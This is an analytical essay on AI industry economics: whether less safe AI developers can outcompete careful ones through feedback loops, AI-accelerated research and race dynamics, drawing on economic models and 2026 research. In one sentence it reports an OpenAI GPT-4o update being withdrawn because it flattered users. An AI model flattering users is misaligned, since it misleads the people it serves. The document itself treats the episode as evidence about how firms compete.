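Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, studied two firms whose costs fall as they gain experience. The firms sell somewhat different products to a series of buyers with varied tastes, and compete for each sale on price. Cabral and Riordan call it *increasing dominance* when the leading firm is more likely to win the next sale. In a stronger version, that chance also rises with the size of its lead, which is close to the case of φ above 1. They prove that both hold if firms care very little about future profits or care about them almost as much as present ones. They also construct examples in which neither holds, so a learning curve alone does not guarantee that the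 leader will extend its lead.

In equilibrium, the stronger version implies that learning makes the firms worse off, even though society gains from it. One likely reason is that both firms cut prices to get the lead and so give away what the lead was worth. A less safe firm could waste its edge in the same way.

Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, studied the question more generally, for investments that lower costs or improve quality. Suppose a research project costs $50 million and would save either of two firms a dollar per customer. The project is worth doing for a firm with 55 million customers but not for one with 45 million, so only the larger firm does it, and its lead is bigger the next year.

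Athey and Schmutzler show that in many standard models of competition, the leader invests more than the others if two conditions hold. Firms must be short-sighted or fix their plans in advance, and further improvement must not cost the leader much more than it costs its rivals. The extra investment does not always increase the leader's market share. An increase is more likely when the investment takes customers from rivals, as advertising often does, than when it draws new customers into the market.

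The exceptions matter for a careful firm that has fallen behind. A leader may have used up the easy improvements. A radical innovation can help the laggard more, because the leader already has a good product and gains less from replacing it. Patient firms that watch and respond to each other can also overturn the pattern.

When customers find it a nuisance to switch, the smaller firm can benefit. A leader with many loyal customers loses a lot of revenue if it cuts its price, so it keeps the price up and lets the smaller firm win the newcomers. Market shares may also drift back towards equality if firms' past investments lose their value quickly, even though the leader invests more every year.

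Each exception acts like a lower φ. φ also need not stay the same over an industry's life, so an edge could compound for a few years and then stop. Mazzucato's *A computational model of economies of scale and market share instability* combines positive and negative feedback between a firm's market share and how fast its costs fall, to reproduce the mix of concentration and instability that real industries go through.

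### A rising minimum scale

With φ = 0.5, the careful firm settles permanently at 45% of the market. This is reassuring only if a firm of that size can still pay for a competitive product. The minimum size needed may be rising, because each generation of the product costs more to develop than the last.

Suppose both firms start with $10 billion in revenue and the minimum starts at $5 billion. In the model, with φ = 0.5, the careful firm grows 81% in the first year and less in each later year. If the minimum rises 50% a year, it overtakes the careful firm's revenue after about eight and a half years. The careful firm then has about $153 billion in revenue, and its rival has only about 15% more, but the careful firm has to close, sell itself or retreat to a niche. If the minimum rises 20% a year instead, the careful firm stays above it for about 31 years.

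Without new customers, the rival would also fall below the minimum seven or eight months later, because the minimum rises by a fixed percentage while the rival's growth slows. But the rival is still open when the careful firm closes, so it can pick up that firm's customers and have the market to itself, even though the gap between the two had looked stable and harmless. If half of the careful firm's revenue moves to the rival, the rival survives for nearly two more years, and longer if the minimum stops rising.

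*Power Couple?* (2026) models AI developers and their electricity supply, and includes a similar exit. Two developers who share a market each have less potential revenue, and if the market is too small to support both, only one remains. Cabral and Riordan found that the possibility of exit also changes how firms behave beforehand. When they added fixed costs that a firm can avoid by closing, their model produced a form of predatory pricing.

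If the minimum rose because of physics or chip prices, it would threaten both firms, whether or not one of them was careless. But the less safe firm's growth can also raise the minimum. Suppose customers only consider products from firms at least half the leader's size. With φ = 0.5, the careful firm never falls below that threshold. With φ = 0.9 it does after about 37 years, with φ = 1 after 10, and with φ = 1.5 after just over two. The 28% share that looked like a decent business at φ = 0.9 is therefore no longer available to the careful firm.

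### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is copying. Suppose the careful firm gives in after a year and adopts the less safe practice. With φ below 1, the gap closes again. With φ = 1, the rival stays about 7% larger permanently. With φ = 1.5, the rival is already 11% larger and keeps pulling away, even though it no longer has an edge. Under increasing returns, a firm that is going to copy has to do it early, which is a reason to expect companies to abandon a safety practice before there is much evidence that it is hurting them.

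Copying technology helps a careful firm that has fallen behind. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies the case of ever-faster growth to whole economies. The most convincing objection there is that laggards can keep up by copying what the leader worked hard to develop. Copying should be even easier between companies that hire from the same pool of engineers. In a RAND model of competing blocs, rivals converge under some conditions, while a permanent gap remains under others.

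The equation also leaves out prices. A less safe firm might use its extra revenue to charge less, which would take customers from the careful firm sooner but leave less money for the next model. The equation also treats all customers as alike. If a fifth of them will buy only from a careful firm, that firm's share cannot fall below a fifth, though that may still be less than the minimum viable scale.

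New firms can also enter the market. A less safe firm that has beaten one careful rival may face another the following year, perhaps one that can build the product more cheaply. If new firms keep entering, the market never reaches the long-run shares in the table.

The last omission is shocks, such as a scandal or a lucky breakthrough. Suppose a scandal halves the less safe firm's size overnight. With φ = 0.5, the firm recovers and the ratio returns to 1.21. With φ = 1, it loses a lead that takes about ten years to build. With φ = 1.5, a scandal in roughly the first two years lets the careful firm win the market, while a later one only delays the less safe firm's victory.

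## Which advantages reinforce themselves in AI

In the two-firm model, a single exponent, φ, set how strongly a firm's size contributed to its growth, but a real AI company has several feedback loops. Customers supply data, revenue buys chips, and current models help build the next ones. Some of these loops are much stronger than others.

### Learning from customers

A chatbot's developer can train on users' prompts, corrections and ratings, which improves the product and attracts more users. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, expect such data to help most with specialised tasks and rare requests. A less safe practice reinforces this advantage if it attracts users, as a flattering model or an ad-funded free version might.

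Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, worked out when the loop protects a leader. In their model, two firms compete on price in each period for customers with identical tastes. A customer values firm i's product at s_i, its quality without any learning, plus f_i(N_i), the improvement the firm has made by learning from N_i earlier periods of customers. Because current customers also provide data that can improve the product later, a firm may sell to them below cost.

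Hagiu and Wright solve the model backwards from the point where neither firm has anything left to learn. Their result amounts to giving each firm a score:

W_i = s_i + (1 − δ) · [f_i(N_i) + δ · f_i(N_i + 1) + δ² · f_i(N_i + 2) + …]

Here δ is the value today of a dollar one period from now. The part after s_i is an average, weighted toward earlier periods, of what learning would add to the product if the firm won every period from now on. The firm with the higher score wins all the customers and keeps them for good.

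The score includes future learning, so a newcomer can beat a leader that has far more data. Suppose a period is a year, δ is 0.9, and customer data can add at most $10 to the value of either product. The leader has learned everything and the newcomer nothing. If learning proceeds steadily up to the limit, the formula gives these results:

| Years of customers needed to learn everything | How much better the newcomer's product must be in other respects |
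|---|---|
| 2 | $1.45 |
| 10 | $4.14 |
| 30 | $7.13 |

The newcomer may have to sell at a loss while it learns, so it needs investors who will cover the losses.

The model is less reassuring when both firms have the same amount left to learn. Suppose each would take ten years to learn everything, but one has a product worth 50 cents more per customer. Without learning, that advantage would earn 50 cents a year, which is worth $5 today. With learning, it is worth $50, because the firm that wins the first year also gets the data, which makes the next year easier to win. Cabral and Riordan found that learning leaves evenly matched firms worse off, but Hagiu and Wright show that when the products differ in quality, learning can leave the winner better off.

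The 50-cent edge is worth $50 when one customer's data improves the product for everybody. A thermostat that learns when its owner gets up improves only for that owner. Hagiu and Wright find that the same firm wins in this case but earns less, because customers foresee that they will become attached to the product and demand a lower price at the start. The edge is worth only $5, the same as if there were no learning. If customers don't think ahead, it is still worth $50.

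A chatbot can learn both from its users as a whole and from each individual user. This combination creates a further problem, even if the chatbot is free and people can leave whenever they like. Someone who switches assistants loses what the old one has learned about her, so she wants to start with the one that other people will choose, since their data will improve it. If everyone expects the established product to win, it can win even if it is worse.

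The model assumes that customers are identical, so one firm always wins the whole market. We therefore can't use it to predict whether a real AI market would end that way. Hagiu and Wright also prove that, when expectations play no part, the firm that wins is the best one for society, but they count only the gains of buyers and sellers. A company that skips a safeguard against weapons misuse could have the higher score and still do more harm than good.

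Hagiu and Wright explain in *Is knowledge power?* that a company's data lead lasts if the data adds a lot of value, goes out of date slowly, and remains useful to collect even when the company already has a lot of it. Rivals must also be unable to find a substitute for the data or copy the improvements made with it. Smart thermostats learn a household's habits so quickly that Nest, which made the first one, now has strong competitors. More data keeps improving self-driving cars, because rare events such as dust storms matter a great deal and a company's cars must drive an enormous number of miles to encounter them.

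Chatbots don't meet these conditions well. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) judge that user data is not the main source of improvement in language models. Developers can also replace some human data with model-generated text, and rivals can observe many of a chatbot's improvements just by using it. The loop may be stronger for AI agents that carry out long jobs, where rare failures are expensive and only a company with many customers sees enough of them to learn from. For ordinary chat, rivals can probably match the improvement that a larger audience brings.

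### Revenue that buys computing power

Developers can predict fairly well how much a model will improve with more computing power, so they can reliably turn extra revenue into a better model. According to Korinek and Vipra, the computing power behind leading models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, and spending on it grew about threefold a year. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. If spending kept growing at that rate, a leading model would need about $3.8 billion of computing in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030.

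Goldman Sachs estimates industry spending at $7 trillion over five years, an average of $1.4 trillion a year. By comparison, OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year, and ads were bringing in $2 billion before the holidays.

When spending grows this fast, a small revenue edge gives a company only a short lead. If a company has 4% more to spend than its rival, which is roughly what ads added at OpenAI, and spending triples every year, the company is about 13 days ahead. If it concentrated the money on training and added $2 billion of ad revenue to a budget of $5 billion (an invented figure), it would be between three and four months ahead.

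Low prices weaken the loop further. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought that in 2024 the leading labs were barely covering the cost of running their models. Customers were getting most of the benefit of better models, which left the labs little money for the next round of investment.

The rising cost is most dangerous for the smallest developers. Korinek and Vipra see growing pressure towards natural monopoly, a market with room for only one company. But the market is growing too, and they could not tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. They think the pressure towards monopoly played an important role in three deals in 2024. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI.

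The same could happen to a careful developer near the minimum viable scale. Losing 4% of its revenue might be decisive, while the same loss would set a larger firm back only a couple of weeks.

### AI that helps to build AI

Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best internal models works faster on the next ones. By November 2026, a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated this effect at Anthropic. The team had spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on its models, computing power and staff, and had interviewed about 15 employees.

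Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other labs' models are included. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

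Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently regards its research methods as a commercial advantage.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. They now expect AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

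Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more research work, as Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more computing power and better methods, but AI researchers speed up only the methods, so methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so the researchers must do four to nine times as much work. Good ideas also become harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times as much work. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve.

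By the same reasoning, a small advantage in research labour produces an even smaller advantage in progress. A lab whose AI did 10% more research work than its rival's would find better methods about 5% faster. After a year it would be less than three weeks ahead, not counting any feedback from that lead.

The feedback can widen the gap in capability without lengthening the lead in time. Suppose one lab is three months ahead, and each lab's speed depends only on how good its models already are. The follower then makes the same progress three months later, so it stays three months behind however much both labs accelerate. But if the pace doubles, those three months contain as much progress as six months did before, and the follower's product compares worse with the leader's. The lead grows beyond three months only if the leader has another advantage, such as more chips or a less safe practice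 that speeds up its research.

The loop could also weaken. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides it into three steps: better models do more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The second could still fail if labs run short of computing power for experiments, although a doubling without such a shortage rules out the most pessimistic versions of this argument.

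Judgment may be another limit, because someone still has to decide what is worth researching. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

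Unlike the data loop, the research loop does not need customers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and that the acceleration is visible only if one includes the unreleased models. A careful company can therefore delay a model's public release, use it for its own research in the meantime, and keep rivals from copying it.

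That makes early release less valuable than it was in 2022, when Anthropic held back Claude and could not have used it for much research. The precautions that set a company back are now more likely to be internal ones, such as finishing safety tests before researchers may use a new model. A rival that skipped such tests would gain speed where the loop is strongest, and its customers could not tell that it had skipped them.

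### Customers who stay put

A personal assistant becomes harder to leave as it learns its owner's habits. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, calls this effect "compounding switching costs". A chatbot customised for a business similarly becomes harder to replace as it learns, but what it learns is used only for that business and does not improve the product for other customers. R Street's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports that companies building on large models complain of high switching costs.

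Letting users take their history with them would make it easier to switch providers, but Hagiu points out that the logs contain the provider's data as well as the user's.

Switching costs protect whichever firm already has the customers, whether or not it is careful. Suppose a fifth of a careful firm's customers reconsider their choice each year (an invented figure) and a rival wins all of them. After three years, the careful firm would still have about half its original customers, and three years is a long time to improve a product in this industry. But switching costs also hurt a careful firm that enters late, because most of the customers it wants already use an assistant that has information about them.

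Default placement puts a product in front of people who never went looking for it. At the end of 2023, according to figures Korinek and Vipra cite, Microsoft had 30% of the generative AI market with products that ran on OpenAI's models, while OpenAI had 39%. Microsoft could offer its version to businesses that already used its software. A US court found that default placement in search brought Google more user data, which helped it improve its results and attract more users. This effect is probably weaker in chat because user data matters less to quality, but default placement still saves a company the cost of finding customers.

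A developer with little revenue can keep up as long as investors expect it to do well later. By 2024 Microsoft had put $11 billion into OpenAI, and Anthropic had money from Alphabet and Amazon. Newsroom America calls Anthropic's autumn 2026 IPO a "blockbuster", so refusing ads has not stopped the company from raising money. But if investors decide that a firm is going to lose, they can quickly stop funding the research that might have saved it.

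### How rivals catch up

Many buyers use several models, perhaps an expensive one for difficult code and a cheap one for summaries. They can move some of their work whenever a better model appears, which keeps more than one developer in business. The unhappy companies R Street describes may have built systems around the quirks of a single model, while a plain request for text is easy to send to another model.

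Rivals can also use *distillation*, which means sending a stronger model a large number of questions and training their own model to answer in the same way. This gives them some of the benefit of the leader's research for the price of the queries. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025. A leader can forbid distillation and close suspicious accounts, but it still has to show its answers to paying customers. Distillation helps a follower catch up more than it helps it overtake the leader, because the follower is copying a model that already exists.

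*Open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, limit what a leader can charge. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it made its money from ads on its social networks. Korinek and Vipra add that the first Llama was clearly behind the best models, so Meta had to give it away to be relevant. The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the leaders. Open-weight models help keep the market open, but users can remove their safeguards, and their low price takes revenue from careful and careless developers alike.

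Employees also take methods with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Korinek and Vipra say that new developers often have to pay extra to hire from the leaders. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in third place on a leading public ranking within 17 months of its founding. But researchers like to work where there are plenty of chips, which helps companies that are already rich.

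### The record of changing leads

The early leader in AI did not pull away, which suggests that these loops were not strong enough to exclude rivals. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model on a ranking in which people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. A year later, 14 companies had models that ranked above the original GPT-4. The ranking implied that OpenAI's newest model would win only 52% of comparisons with Google's and 57% with Meta's, which ranked fifth.

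People hardly notice a short lead. By the ranking's formula, the same OpenAI model would have beaten the original GPT-4, which was almost a year and a half older, only about 68% of the time. The difference is probably larger on hard professional tasks, but a rival a few months behind can evidently still satisfy most people in ordinary conversation.

The lead kept changing in 2025. In January DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best at reasoning. In November Google's Gemini 3 topped a leading public ranking. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon afterwards told staff to postpone other projects, including advertising, and concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Competition over quality thus briefly delayed advertising, a less safe practice.

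OpenAI, the early leader, also lost market share, at least among businesses. Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40%. Menlo has a stake in the result as an investor in Anthropic, but even a much smaller shift would be hard to explain if OpenAI's early lead had been compounding.

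By late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models close to the best available. OpenAI still reached more than a billion people a week, so its lead among consumers had lasted much longer than its lead in quality. Habit is a likely reason. That large audience did not keep OpenAI's models ahead, which is further evidence that the data loop is weak.

The record is weaker evidence about the research loop. METR dates the faster progress at Anthropic from October 2025, so most of these changes of leader came before AI was doing much of the research. Because public rankings leave out unreleased models, a widening gap between labs also might not show up in them for months.

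### From a modest edge to exclusion

User data, switching costs and default placement mostly delay rivals. They could be stronger barriers in a market for personal assistants, where people want the product they expect others to choose and are reluctant to leave it. Even there, a careful firm can still enter if it has a clearly better product and patient investors.

Computing costs can force a firm out, but mainly one already close to the minimum scale. Among the largest developers, the research loop is the advantage most likely to let a firm with a modest lead drive out its rivals. This would require a few months' lead to become so valuable that buyers lost interest in the second-best model, and the leader to keep its best methods and models from rivals. Neither had clearly happened by December 2026, although faster progress and unreleased models make both more plausible.

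Advertising strengthens only the weaker feedback loops, by bringing in more users and a few percent more revenue. A company that refuses ads is therefore in less danger of being driven out than one that restricts its own researchers while a rival lets AI do research unchecked.

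## Why careful firms copy careless ones

Shleifer's manufacturers start hiring children only after a rival's lower prices have cut into their profits. An AI company may drop a precaution sooner, because it expects a rival to do so and does not want to fall behind. Several economists have modelled this decision, and in all their models competition can push firms into risks that none of them wants. The models differ on whether more rivals, or a worse possible disaster, make the problem bigger.

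### When to release

Choi and colleagues imagine two firms that have each built an AI product without knowing whether it is safe. Each can release its product now, or test it for one period and release it in the next. Five numbers describe the situation:

- λ (lambda) is the probability that a product is unsafe.
- L is what an unsafe product costs the firm that releases it. The unit is the profit that a safe product would earn in one period with the market to itself.
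- δ (delta) is the weight of the second period's profits relative to the first's.
- ρ (rho) measures how closely the two products' risks are related. At 0 they are independent, and at 1 either both products are safe or both are unsafe.
- k is the share of the market that a firm keeps in the second period if it released first and its rival followed. It lies between a half and 1.

In the simplest version of the model, testing is perfect. A firm that waits learns whether its product is safe and releases it only if it is. If the firm releases early instead, it learns this from its customers and withdraws the product if it causes harm.

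Consider the first period on its own. A firm that releases an untested product and has the market to itself can expect to earn

E_s = (1 − λ) − λL

If E_s is positive, both firms release immediately and neither regrets it. When E_s is negative, an untested product loses money on average, so two firms that could make a binding agreement would both wait.

Going first also brings an advantage in the second period, but only if both products are safe, because otherwise at most one firm is still selling. A firm's own product is safe with probability 1 − λ. If it is, the rival's product is safe with probability 1 − λ + ρλ. The firm that went first then has a share of k instead of a half, so its gain from going first is

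E_p = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

If the rival waits, a firm that releases early takes the whole first-period loss in exchange for E_p, so it will do so only if E_p is larger than that loss. If the rival releases early and the firm joins in, the two split the market and, in this model, the liability too, so the firm takes only half the loss. Joining also denies the rival a head start, which is again worth E_p. The firm will therefore join if E_p is more than half the loss. Choi and colleagues call this extra temptation the fear of missing out.

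For example, let λ = 0.3, L = 2.5, δ = 1 and ρ = 0.8. Then E_s is 0.7 − 0.75 = −0.05, and E_p is 0.658 × (k − ½). The table gives each firm's expected profit.

| Share the first mover keeps | E_p | Both release early | Only one does: its profit, and its rival's | Both wait | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.066 | 0.346 | 0.387 and 0.305 | 0.371 | Both release early |
| 55% | 0.033 | 0.346 | 0.354 and 0.338 | 0.371 | Both release early, or both wait |
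| 53% | 0.020 | 0.346 | 0.341 and 0.351 | 0.371 | Both wait |

Each firm earns about 0.35 when both rush and 0.37 when both wait. If the first mover keeps 60% of the market, both firms rush anyway. A firm can raise its profit from 0.37 to 0.39 by releasing early if its rival waits, and would get only 0.31 by waiting if its rival rushes. At 55%, each firm will wait if it trusts the other to do the same, but a believable rumour of an early release could lead both to rush. At 53%, the head start is too small to justify the risk, whatever the rival does.

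The cut-offs are about 54% and 58%. Nobody can measure a first-mover advantage in AI that precisely, so a firm may not know which of these situations it is in.

If a safe product would earn $10 billion in a period, rushing costs each firm $250 million. The public may lose far more, because L includes only the harm that the firm has to pay for. When both firms rush, there is a 34% chance that at least one unsafe product reaches the public, whereas perfect tests would keep every unsafe product off the market if both waited.

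Similar products make a race more likely, because they raise the chance that both are safe and will compete later. With independent risks (ρ = 0) and a 60% share for the first mover, E_p falls to 0.049, just below the loss of 0.05, so both firms waiting is again a stable outcome. The leading AI companies build their models in much the same way, so their risks are probably highly correlated.

The fear of missing out depends on the assumption that liability is proportional to market share. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, since a firm with half the users does about half the damage, but less reasonable for a model that helps someone make a weapon, because one user may be enough. If an unsafe product cost its maker 2.5 however few people used it, only one of the two firms would release early at 60%.

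### Waiting for a rival to test the market

Real tests miss some faults, which customers then discover. If two rival firms sell similar products, each can learn about its own product by watching what happens to the other's. This gives both firms a reason to delay release, even when they would earn more in total if one of them released first.

Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated, tests catch 80% of unsafe products, λ is 0.36 and the first mover keeps 55% of the market, with L and δ as before. Under Choi and colleagues' formulas, each firm earns 0.16 if neither releases early. If only one does, it earns 0.09, while its rival learns from watching it and earns 0.29. So neither releases early, although their combined profit would rise from 0.32 to 0.38 if one of them did.

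Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but it is insufficient only from the firms' point of view. They find that when an unsafe product would do great harm to the public, society is usually best off if neither firm releases early. In that case, the public is safer when each firm waits for the other to take the risk.

The firms' behavior also changes as products become more likely to be unsafe. When L and δ both equal 1, the firms race at first, then hold back more than is good for them as the danger grows. Once a product is more than about 73% likely to be unsafe, no firm wants to release early, with or without competition. In this model, then, racing is a problem at moderate risks, when a firm loses only a little on average by skipping the tests.

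All this assumes that a firm can withdraw a harmful product before it does more damage. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days when it turned out to flatter users. But a company that releases an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Waiting for a competitor to go first works better with advertising than with model releases. Anthropic and Google can see whether ads drive users away from ChatGPT before deciding whether to put ads in their own chatbots, while OpenAI takes the risk of losing users.

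### More firms in the race

The release model has only two firms, so it cannot show what happens when more firms compete. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

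They also find that firms expect to gain from AGI until the market reaches a critical size, beyond which they expect to lose but still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, published an account of the paper in which Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

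An example with invented numbers, simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. The first firm to reach AGI gains 1, and every firm loses 2 if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to the resources it puts into speed. The chance of a catastrophe equals the share of its resources that the winner put into speed. If each firm chooses the share that is best for itself, given the others' choices, the results are as follows.

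| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, which is also the risk of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | +0.14 |
| 3 | 18% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 21% | −0.26 |
| 10 | 23% | −0.38 |

Three firms would all be better off if nobody built AGI, since each would then have a payoff of zero. But a firm that dropped out alone could expect a payoff of about −0.29, even if the other two slowed down in response, because it would still suffer in a catastrophe and could no longer win.

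In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the market's size. Below a critical size, firms spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the risk, while above it the risk rises. If only a few firms are competing, the revenue from a less safe practice such as advertising could in principle pay for safety work that matters more.

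The model could also explain why AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that binds every firm would relieve the pressure on each of them, and so would a rival's promise to slow down, if they could believe it.

### The most reckless firm sets the level

An earlier paper by one of the same economists, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. It gives the historical example of the atomic bomb, which some Manhattan Project physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere. In the model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning, but beyond some level, which nobody knows in advance, the technology destroys everyone.

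Whether that happens depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A player with tighter restrictions than its rival therefore makes nobody safer, including itself, and is less likely to win. It does better by copying the rival, so all the players end up with the same restrictions, no matter how much their values differ.

Polborn proves that a level of risk can last only if the most reckless player, the one who cares most about winning relative to surviving, does not want to increase it. The other players' preferences make no difference. The most reckless player has no one more careless to copy, so only its own fear of catastrophe can hold it back.

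In Polborn's numerical example, the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. The lowest risk that can last is then

P = 1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) · (1 + π/N) / (απ)]

N is the number of players. π (pi) is how much the most reckless player values winning, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. α (alpha) measures how strongly the contest favours the more powerful technology. If α is 30, a player whose technology is 5% stronger than its only rival's wins about 81% of the time.

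When α, which sets how much a small technical lead matters, is 30, two players who both value winning at 0.02 can keep the risk of catastrophe down to 13%. Replacing one of them with a player who values winning at 0.1 raises the risk to 42%, even though this more reckless player still fears a catastrophe ten times as much as it wants to win. The remaining careful player also takes more risk, although its preferences haven't changed. If α is only 3, the risk with the same reckless player is about 7%.

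This fits the careful firm's predicament in AI better than greed does. One company that cares a little more about winning can set the standard for all of them, provided that small differences in capability decide who wins. The lead has kept changing since 2023, which suggests that these differences have not decided much so far.

Polborn's formula also gives a lower risk when there are more players. With α at 30 and π at 0.1, the risk falls from 42% with two players to 32% with five and 21% with ten. Each extra competitor reduces the chance that being slightly more reckless will win a player the contest, but doesn't change the chance that it will kill them.

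In the AGI example above, by contrast, a firm's carelessness can cause a catastrophe only if that firm wins. As the number of firms grows, each firm's chance of winning falls, so it has less reason to be careful. Fewer competitors would therefore be safer if only the first AGI could cause a catastrophe, but if any leading company's model could cause one, merging companies until two were left might be the worst arrangement.

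### Earlier races

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that differ in skill and choose how much safety to give up for speed. The first to finish wins, and only the winner's level of safety affects the risk of disaster. All the teams have the same level of enmity, meaning how much each would hate to see another team succeed. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

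Suppose that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest, and that no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. At full enmity, the risk of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity is half as strong, the risk falls to 60% with five teams and to zero with two, because neither of the two minds losing enough to give up any safety.

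In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assume that strategies spread by imitation, rather than that every developer calculates its best strategy. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some start carefully and then copy their opponent's last move. A careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. In the main version of the model, the setback harms nobody else.

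Suppose the race is short and the final prize is far larger than any other payoff. If every developer is careless, the prize arrives s times as fast, but each developer loses its winnings with probability p. Developers as a group therefore do better with precautions if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But a careful developer who meets a careless one gets nothing, so if half of its opponents are careless, it does better with precautions only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

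If careless developers work 1.5 times as fast, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two, all developers would be better off if everyone were careful, but carelessness still spreads. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that haste is better for the developers as a group, so a rule against it would do harm. That conclusion would not hold if haste did great harm to people other than the developers, which the main version of their model does not count in its measure of welfare.

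A long race is much safer, because developers can earn a steady income along the way and the final prize matters less. The pressure to copy a careless rival should therefore grow when companies believe the finish is near. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast of automated AI research in 2027 will believe that it is.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had 338 people play a similar race in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and had a higher immediate payoff. It also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

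The preregistered predictions failed. People who faced a maximum risk of 90% played unsafe about as often as those who faced 60%, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an unplanned analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just made one.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind made more unsafe moves, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and it seemed to reverse among players who had just made an unsafe move themselves. The experiment somewhat supports the idea that people copy a careless rival, though players in a short game are very different from a company with a board and lawyers.

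### A disaster that everyone shares

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the threat of even a severe disaster won't frighten all competitors into caution if it would hit them equally, contrary to what people often assume.

Suppose that whoever deploys AGI first has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 1,000 (the numbers are invented). Going first is worth 80 − 200 = −120 on average, and letting the rival go first is worth −200. Going first is therefore better by 80, and would be even if each side lost a million in the disaster, because the risk of that loss is the same whoever goes first. Tan calls the conditions under which racers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the disaster gets worse.

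The argument depends on the rival going ahead whatever the firm does. If the rival would also wait, waiting is worth zero, much better than −120. Tan thinks it is unrealistic to expect the rival to wait once a race is under way.

A careful firm may have even more reason to hurry. Suppose it puts its own risk of causing the disaster at 10% and the rival's at 20%. Going first is now better by 190, and a worse disaster would make the firm even more eager to go first. Two firms can both reason this way if each believes it is the safer one.

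Private harm works differently because, in Choi and colleagues' model, the firm that releases an unsafe product bears that harm, L, and can avoid it by waiting. A larger L therefore makes the firm more cautious, whatever its rival does. In the example above, raising L from 2.5 to 2.6 would make waiting a stable outcome even when the first mover keeps 60% of the market. Above about 2.8, waiting would be the only stable outcome.

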